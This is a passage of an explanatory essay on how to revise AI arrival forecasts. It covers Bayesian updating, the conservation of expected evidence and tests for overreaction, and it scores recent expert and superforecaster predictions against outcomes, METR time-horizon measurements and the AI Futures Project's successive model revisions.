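If the evidence appears, only the top row is still possible, and the fast world's share of it is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. If the year ends without it, the fast world's share is 0.05/0.65, or 0.08. The same calculation is quicker with odds. The fast world starts at odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 gives 4 to 3.

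To forecast an arrival date, the forecaster needs a curve for each world showing the chance that AGI arrives by each year. If the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, her overall chance starts at 22.5%. It rises to 39% if the evidence appears and falls to 14% if it doesn't.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a real example of updating a forecast after very fast progress failed to appear. At the start of 2025, its author gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. For example, models might have become able to complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was in fact perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jump, and the author lowered the 25% to 15%. This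 changes the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, which implies a likelihood ratio of about one half. The chance by 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, so the probability of full automation arriving between the two dates rose from 25% to 30%.

A reader of the post objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, an unimpressive GPT-5 was fairly likely even in a fast world, and the ratio should have been closer to one. People who disagree about how far to update often accept the same result but differ over how probable it was under the hypothesis they are testing.

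Counting the same result twice gives it too much weight in the forecast. For example, a laboratory announces that its model finished the month-long project, and a newspaper reports it the next day. A forecaster who multiplies by four each time ends up with odds of 16 to 3, or 84%, instead of 57%. The likelihood ratio for the second report should use the probability of seeing it given that she has already seen the first. A newspaper would probably repeat the announcement under either hypothesis, so that ratio is about one. A repeat of the test by outsiders is stronger evidence than the newspaper report because the model could have failed it.

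Double counting evidence is harder to notice when the original forecast already reflects it. Respondents in late 2023 had already seen GPT-4, so nobody should adjust their curve for it. A forecaster who has removed the probability assigned to the past three years because nobody announced the system also should not lower her estimate again for the same reason.

### Revisions that a forecaster can foresee

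Before the year begins, the forecaster in the example expects a 35% chance of ending at 0.57 and a 65% chance of ending at 0.08. The average, using the unrounded figures, is 0.25, which is where she started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave this rule its name. It follows from splitting the probability of a hypothesis H according to whether the evidence E appears:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

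A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. If she expects next year's evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

The rule applies to the average revision, so a forecaster can still predict which way her estimate will probably move. In the example, she can be 65% confident that it will fall. She shouldn't lower it yet, because the less likely rise would be much larger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point with someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She has a 99% chance of becoming one percentage point more confident and a 1% chance of losing all 99 points. Carlsmith also shows that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, or more than a 10%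 chance that it will ever grow tenfold.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned about people who react strongly to news they had expected. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, and the release of a scary smart GPT-6 should raise it by only eight percentage points. Someone who says 10% today and 50% after the release has ignored their own forecast of GPT-6. Carlsmith admits that he too felt a jolt when he used one of the new language models, even though he had expected them to improve fast.

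The rule also holds for the passage of time, even though the chance of HLMI by 2047 predictably falls with every year that HLMI fails to arrive. The 2023 curve gave a 9% chance that HLMI would exist by now, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and a 91% chance that it would not, which gives the present figure of 45%. The weighted average is still 50%. A comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives a simpler example, in which someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of seeing a zero starts at 65%. If none comes up, the chance falls every day, to 10% before the last roll, even though nobody has made a mistake.

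No such rule applies to the median year. In 2023, there was a 91% chance that the survey's median would move later by the end of 2026 just because time had passed. Repeated small delays in someone's median date are therefore weak evidence that they were too optimistic.

The post examines whether forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, drift in predictable ways. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, forecasts that rose one day tended to fall the next, which the author attributed to noise. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum from one day to the next, but none over two days. The crowd seems to take in news quickly, at least on questions with enough forecasters.

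### Forecasts that move too much

An outsider can check whether a forecaster's revisions are too large without knowing what evidence she saw. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test that uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period.

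In the fast-world example, uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. If the evidence appears, the probability rises by 0.32 to 57%. Movement, the square of that change, is 0.103, and uncertainty rises to 0.245 because 57% is closer to 50% than 25% is. If the evidence doesn't appear, movement is 0.030 and uncertainty falls to 0.071. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, 0.35 and 0.65, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.056.

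The two averages match because of the conservation rule. If p is the present probability and p′ the next one, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero whenever p′ averages p. If the average difference is positive, the forecaster's probabilities tend to slide back toward 50%, as they would if she kept overreacting and then retreating. Augenblick and Rabin test for this by averaging the difference over many revisions and checking whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain.

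They applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half.

How much people overreact probably depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI through a steady stream of product launches gets mostly weak evidence, and so may overreact to it.

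A single series of forecasts rarely shows whether a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Passing that threshold would take 30 swings of 30 percentage points each. Their simulations suggest that the true threshold is about half as high, but even 15 such swings are more than most people publish. Careless reporting also inflates movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, notes that noise in the reported probabilities can make a rational agent appear to overreact. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain their 20% only if it was implausibly large.

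The test works only on the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. It doesn't work on an expected year, because without limits on the possible outcomes, a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values. A forecaster whose expected year goes from 2032 to 2035 and back to 2031 may have done nothing wrong. Passing the test doesn't show much skill either, since someone who ignores all evidence and never changes her probability also passes, with no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

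### When a milestone arrives early

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2023 that AI would reach a programming milestone in 2030 and AGI in 2040, but the milestone arrives in 2026. She can revise the AGI date in several ways that give very different answers.

She can shift the whole curve four years earlier, which puts AGI in 2036. That makes sense if AI got a one-time boost and will now progress at the pace she originally expected. Or she can compress the curve. The milestone took three years instead of seven, so she multiplies the original 17-year wait for AGI by 3/7 and gets 2030. This is right only if the faster pace continues as the problems get harder. The same method can lengthen a forecast when progress is slower than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development. At those speeds,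 something the scenario placed 24 months after its start would take between 27 and 34 months.

Finally, she can reweight her hypotheses with likelihood ratios, as in the fast-world example. This is usually the best method, because she doesn't have to choose one explanation. "A one-time boost" and "a lasting change of pace" can each be a hypothesis with its own curve. But she has to assign a probability to the early milestone under each hypothesis, and those probabilities are mostly judgment.

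The 2023 survey shows how badly the mechanical methods can fail. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. A solution in 2026 comes after 3 years, 24 years early. Shifting the HLMI curve by 24 years moves its median from 2047 to 2023, the year of the survey. Multiplying the 24-year wait for HLMI by 3/27 instead moves the median to the summer of 2026.

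These dates are absurd because success in mathematics is a poor sign of being able to do everything. The same respondents thought AI would be able to wire a new house after 17 years and solve such a problem ten years after that. If AI solves the problem first, they were wrong about which task was harder, and much of the surprise is about mathematics. Carlsmith likewise suggests that beating people at chess turned out to be weaker evidence about AI than many had thought.

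Reweighting can allow for this. If an early success in mathematics has a probability of 0.8 in the fast world and 0.6 in the slow one, the probability of the fast world rises only from 25% to 31%. The forecaster should also include the milestones that came late or have not yet come. The survey asked about 39 tasks, and anyone who counts only the early ones will conclude that everything is ahead of schedule.

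### When the model is wrong

Reweighting fails when all of the hypotheses predict the evidence poorly. Suppose the forecaster had given the mathematical result a probability of 1% in the fast world and 0.01% in the slow one. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the probability of the fast world rises from 25% to 97%. This means only that the result was less unlikely in the fast world than in the slow one. Averaged across both worlds, she had given the result a chance of about one in 400, so she should suspect that she has left out a possibility, such as a world in which AI excels wherever a computer can check the answer and lags elsewhere.

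Some revisions have little to do with events. In July 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median year for AGI from 2031 to 2033, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists corrections to the group's timelines model among the reasons. Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on geopolitical questions, had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, but in January 2023 their average 50% date was 2041. Samotsvety (2023) attributed the change partly to working with the latest AI systems, but also to more time to think and less reliance on general formulas such as Laplace's.

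Such corrections can be justified, but the new dates don't mean that progress has sped up or slowed down. The forecaster can't fix a faulty model by multiplying its output by a likelihood ratio, because the ratio may have come from the same model. She has to build a new curve and reapply the old evidence to it.

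## What scored predictions say about correcting the experts

Nobody can yet check a forecast that HLMI will arrive by 2047. But the people who make such forecasts often also predict next year's test scores and company revenues, and anyone can check those predictions a year later. If a group repeatedly underestimates a year's progress, its date for HLMI may also be too late, and a reader could move it earlier.

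In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed research on expert judgment, which found that experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI may wait decades to find out, so Armstrong and Sotala wanted to check these forecasters' partial predictions along the way. But Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who is reliable on short-term, precise questions may be unreliable on long-term, vague ones.

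### A year of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in AI for a survey by the AI Digest. These are the mostly junior AI professionals mentioned earlier, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. Where the table gives two starting values, the second is the best known score after OpenAI's o3 model appeared partway through the survey.

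| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
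| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecaster was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. The Cybench forecast was too low partly because many respondents thought laboratories would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny.

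Revenue was the most striking miss. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure, while actual growth was about 4.8-fold. In proportional terms, the outdated figure and the unexpectedly fast growth each explain about half of the miss.

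Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training much help with such weapons.

A group that expected HLMI very early had thus forecast the year's benchmarks well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that this would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. The likelihood ratio between early and late dates was close to one, so the scores give little reason to prefer either.

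This is possible because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over how closely benchmark scores track progress toward HLMI.

### Panels that were too slow

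LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, was much further off. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

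The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. When the panel made its forecasts, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI models' 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research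 Institute.

The experts' later dates imply that they expected a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert gave only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which means doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals held both views. Still, if the panel expected the trend to slow that soon, its AGI median of 2050 may depend on the same assumption.

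The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a longer test. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

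| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than domain experts, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the scored questions, the two groups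 were about equally accurate.

Todd (2026) more recently scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

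Todd, a LEAP panelist, had been more bullish than most. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but reports that models scored 53% a year before that. His figure may be higher than the institute's 33% because the benchmark's problems change. He was closer on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. He may have been too optimistic about revenue. The forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, including Todd, were right.

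AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the AI Impacts survey of late 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

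### Older predictions that came too early

Armstrong and Sotala found the opposite error in older forecasts. They collected 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date. Fifteen of those dates had passed without human-level AI. They classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The failed predictions had a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage and that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases.

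One popular explanation for forecasts of AI in 20 years is that the date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for the researcher to be proved wrong in mid-career. Similar forecasts still appear. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put HLMI 24 years away, and the LEAP panel's median forecast for AGI in 2026 was also 24 years away.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column when they compared experts with non-experts, and they accept the correction. The column showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and others counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that fell 10 to 25 years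 ahead was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Predictions still clustered in every group except the last, but the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions no longer held.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Half of those six are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions will always tend to be shorter than predictions in general, so if recent predictions look like the failed ones, they must differ from the full set of older predictions. A predicted wait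 that stays at about 20 years isn't necessarily a sign of bias either, since a constant hazard rate produces the same result.

The way researchers collected the predictions also favored early dates. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of Kurzweil and Kapor, who bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The dataset included Kurzweil, who bet that one would, but not Kapor. An early survey by Donald Michie suggests that ordinary researchers were more cautious than those who made public predictions. Its 63 respondents gave a median of fifty years, while all six public predictions in the dataset from before 1980 were for less than thirty.

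Even so, the usual advice for a long time was to move researchers' dates later. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argued that self-selection among AI researchers probably makes combined predictions decades too early. When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an older set of predictions by researchers about particular milestones, six had been too early and six too late. Correcting the experts on either of these grounds would have made the forecasts of the past 18 months worse.

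### Turning errors into corrections

One way to use the scores is to give more weight to whoever was more accurate. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and domain experts 46%, though only five domain experts answered. Weighting the two groups equally gives a combined forecast of 33%.

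The ratios in the tournament table show how much better the domain experts did on each AI question. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get a weight of 65 to 1 for the domain experts. That practically discards the superforecasters and gives 46% for AGI by 2050. But the same few models did well on all of these tests, so the four results are more like one piece of evidence. Using the typical single ratio, about 2.8, as the weight gives 39%. No weighting can give more than 46%, even though the domain experts also underestimated the pace of AI progress.

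Another correction changes the width of a forecaster's intervals. Someone whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes should widen them, and someone whose intervals almost always contain the outcome well inside the bounds should narrow them. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, pass a demanding two-hour Turing test. Their 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, or 13 to 98 years from 2022. Widening it by half on a logarithmic scale, while keeping the median at 2060, gives 8 to 157 years, or 2030 to 2179. Assuming a bell curve on that scale, the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 rises from well under 0.1% to about 1%.

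Widening forecast intervals helps if outcomes fall outside them on both sides. Recent AI progress has mostly been faster than forecast, which suggests shifting the whole forecast toward faster progress. It takes many scored questions to tell whether intervals are too narrow. Three of the five outcomes Todd forecast fell inside his intervals. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside about a quarter of the time.

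The correction with the largest effect shortens the experts' timeline in proportion to how much faster AI is progressing than they expected. The LEAP experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is 1.2 doublings. If it reaches six hours, as Todd forecast, it will have doubled twice, which is 1.7 times the expected pace. If it reaches only four hours, the pace will be 1.2 times what they expected. The panel's conditional median for AGI was 24 years away, and dividing by these factors shortens that to about 14 or 20 years.

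| Assumed pace, relative to what the panel expected | Median year for AGI |
|---|---|
| As expected | 2050 |
| 1.2 times as fast throughout | 2046 |
| 1.7 times as fast throughout | 2040 |
| 1.7 times as fast for three years, then as expected | 2048 |

In the last row, three fast years produce about five years' worth of progress, which shortens the 24 years by only two. How long the faster pace lasts therefore matters more than whether the factor is 1.2 or 1.7, and a year of scores provides almost no evidence of how long it will last.

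The factor also depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. For the AI Digest forecasters, the actual gain was 1.06 times the expected gain on RE-Bench, 1.7 times on Cybench and, measured from o3's score, less than 0.6 times on SWE-bench Verified. The median of their five benchmark factors is 1.06, which would leave a 2030 date for HLMI almost unchanged. LEAP's experts expected AI to take five years to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, but it took weeks. Dividing their expected wait for AGI by that factor would put AGI less than a year away, but the factor is based on only a few programming problems.

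### How much correction the record supports

Benchmarks are at best an indirect measure of progress toward HLMI. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a system with millions of lines of code. A score can also rise faster than the ability it measures. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. If so, the tournament's forecasters were less wrong about AI's knowledge than their MMLU forecasts imply.

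This objection is weaker for revenue, since customers pay for work they find useful. Both the AI Digest respondents and the superforecasters underestimated revenue. The objection is also weaker for mathematics, now that AI has solved problems whose answers nobody knew. But neither result is much evidence about nursing, plumbing or running a company, all of which HLMI has to cover.

The misses also amount to fewer independent errors than they seem to. Epoch AI observes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. Todd traces many of his own errors to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same on a dozen questions would have predicted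 too little progress on all of them, and the twelve errors would show only that the new trend had lasted.

A forecaster may also have already corrected their own errors. Todd had assumed that benchmark scores rise by a steady number of points, but going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected this and his other early mistake by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A reader who adjusts those later forecasts toward faster progress because of his early mistakes would be correcting for them twice. The LEAP panel apparently still underestimated progress in spring 2026, so adjusting its forecasts is easier to justify.

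Of these exercises, only the tournament has compared short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs across many people. The correlations between participants' scores and their estimates of various existential risks were all close to zero. The comparison concerned catastrophes, not arrival dates, and it included questions on energy and weapons. But it does not support the idea that the people who best predicted the last few years should be trusted about 2050.

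The evidence therefore supports forecasting faster progress than the LEAP panel does over the next two or three years, but changing its later dates much less. For AGI, this gives roughly the last row of the table, with a median of 2048 and somewhat more probability on the late 2020s. The tournament results also suggest checking any such correction against a simple formula that extends the existing trend. The median of many participants was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat such a formula.

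## How forecasts are revised with models and measured trends

When a forecaster uses an explicit model, readers can see which input was revised each time the forecast changes. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, its members' inputs and a post about each revision. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the group moved its dates later once and earlier three times. Some of these revisions came from faster progress than expected, and others from changed assumptions.

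### How METR measures a time horizon

The group built its model around METR's time horizon. METR gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI models, and uses the time people need as the measure of difficulty. For each AI model it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, that probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter. If h is ten hours and b is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about one hour.

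The time-horizon measure becomes less precise as AI models approach the top of its range. In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has very few long tasks and has often estimated, rather than measured, how long people take to do them. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, its results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would drop to half.

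The human completion times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change the trend's slope. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people and so underestimated how long those tasks take, but this bias has not been tested.

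METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted through the easier range makes past progress look faster than it was.

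METR has since extended the test. The November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

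### From a time horizon to a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the version of the model that the group released in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), which a company reaches when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest forecast needs the current time horizon h, its doubling time d, and the horizon H that an AC would have:

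time until AC = d × log₂(H / h)

In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. If an AC needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 1,333-fold, which takes 10.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the AC arrives about three and a half years later, in autumn 2029.

The full model lets the doubling time change. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Shortages of chips, money or staff can slow its growth, while AI that helps with programming speeds it up. Even without that help, the group expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

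After the AC milestone, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. AI reaches the SAR milestone when it matches the best human researcher at this skill. How soon that happens depends partly on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the project.

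Each author gives a range for every uncertain input. The computer draws one value from each range, simulates the coming years, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that have reached a milestone by year t is the arrival distribution F(t). The authors then adjust the result by hand. In December, Lifland moved the model's AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

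METR's measurements establish the current time horizon and, less firmly, its recent doubling time. The horizon required for an AC is a guess, as are how much the trend steepens and much of what the model assumes about research taste. The group acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs rest on data.

### Later dates in December

The December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model the group had published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The date moved mostly because the group corrected the model, lowering its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. New evidence of slow progress played only a small part.

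Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, made the change look bigger by comparing the new model's date with 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so comparing an old most likely year with a new median shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. The newspapers also presented dates calculated from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

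### New data and new assumptions in April

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons:

- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizon.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
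- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Only the results for the three AI models are clearly new data. Version 1.1 is a revised measurement method, and it showed a faster trend than the previous version. The shorter doubling time reflects the new method, the new results and a reassessment of old ones, while the lower requirement reflects a change of judgment.

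The simple formula gives an idea of how much the last two changes matter. These dates start from a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | autumn 2031 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | early 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | spring 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | autumn 2029 |

Shortening the doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months, and lowering the requirement by nine. Together they save two years, of which roughly a third comes from Kokotajlo's new guess about what an AC needs. (His published medians are earlier than these dates because the full model includes steepening and automation.)

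Opus 4.6 was a data point in the forecast, supported the shorter doubling time, and persuaded Kokotajlo to lower the time horizon required to replace programmers. Lowering the requirement is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its measured horizon suggested, since a shorter horizon would then be enough. But if he was impressed by the same long coding tasks that METR had measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

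The faster trend had support beyond the group's own judgment. In January, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

### Coding uplift and revenue in August

By August the group doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an AC. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two other ways of setting the requirement. The authors prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

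Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an AC would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028. The group preferred this method partly because the uplift an AC would provide is less uncertain than its time horizon.

The current uplift is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. If Kokotajlo's other estimates stay the same, a current uplift of 1.2 moves his AC forecast to May 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

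The estimate of the doubling time draws on two Anthropic staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong model. But the AI Futures Project notes that the first figure was a median among people chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while the second was a geometric mean. Some of the rise could come from the change in sample and statistic. Kokotajlo uses a longer doubling time of five months, mainly in deference to other researchers.

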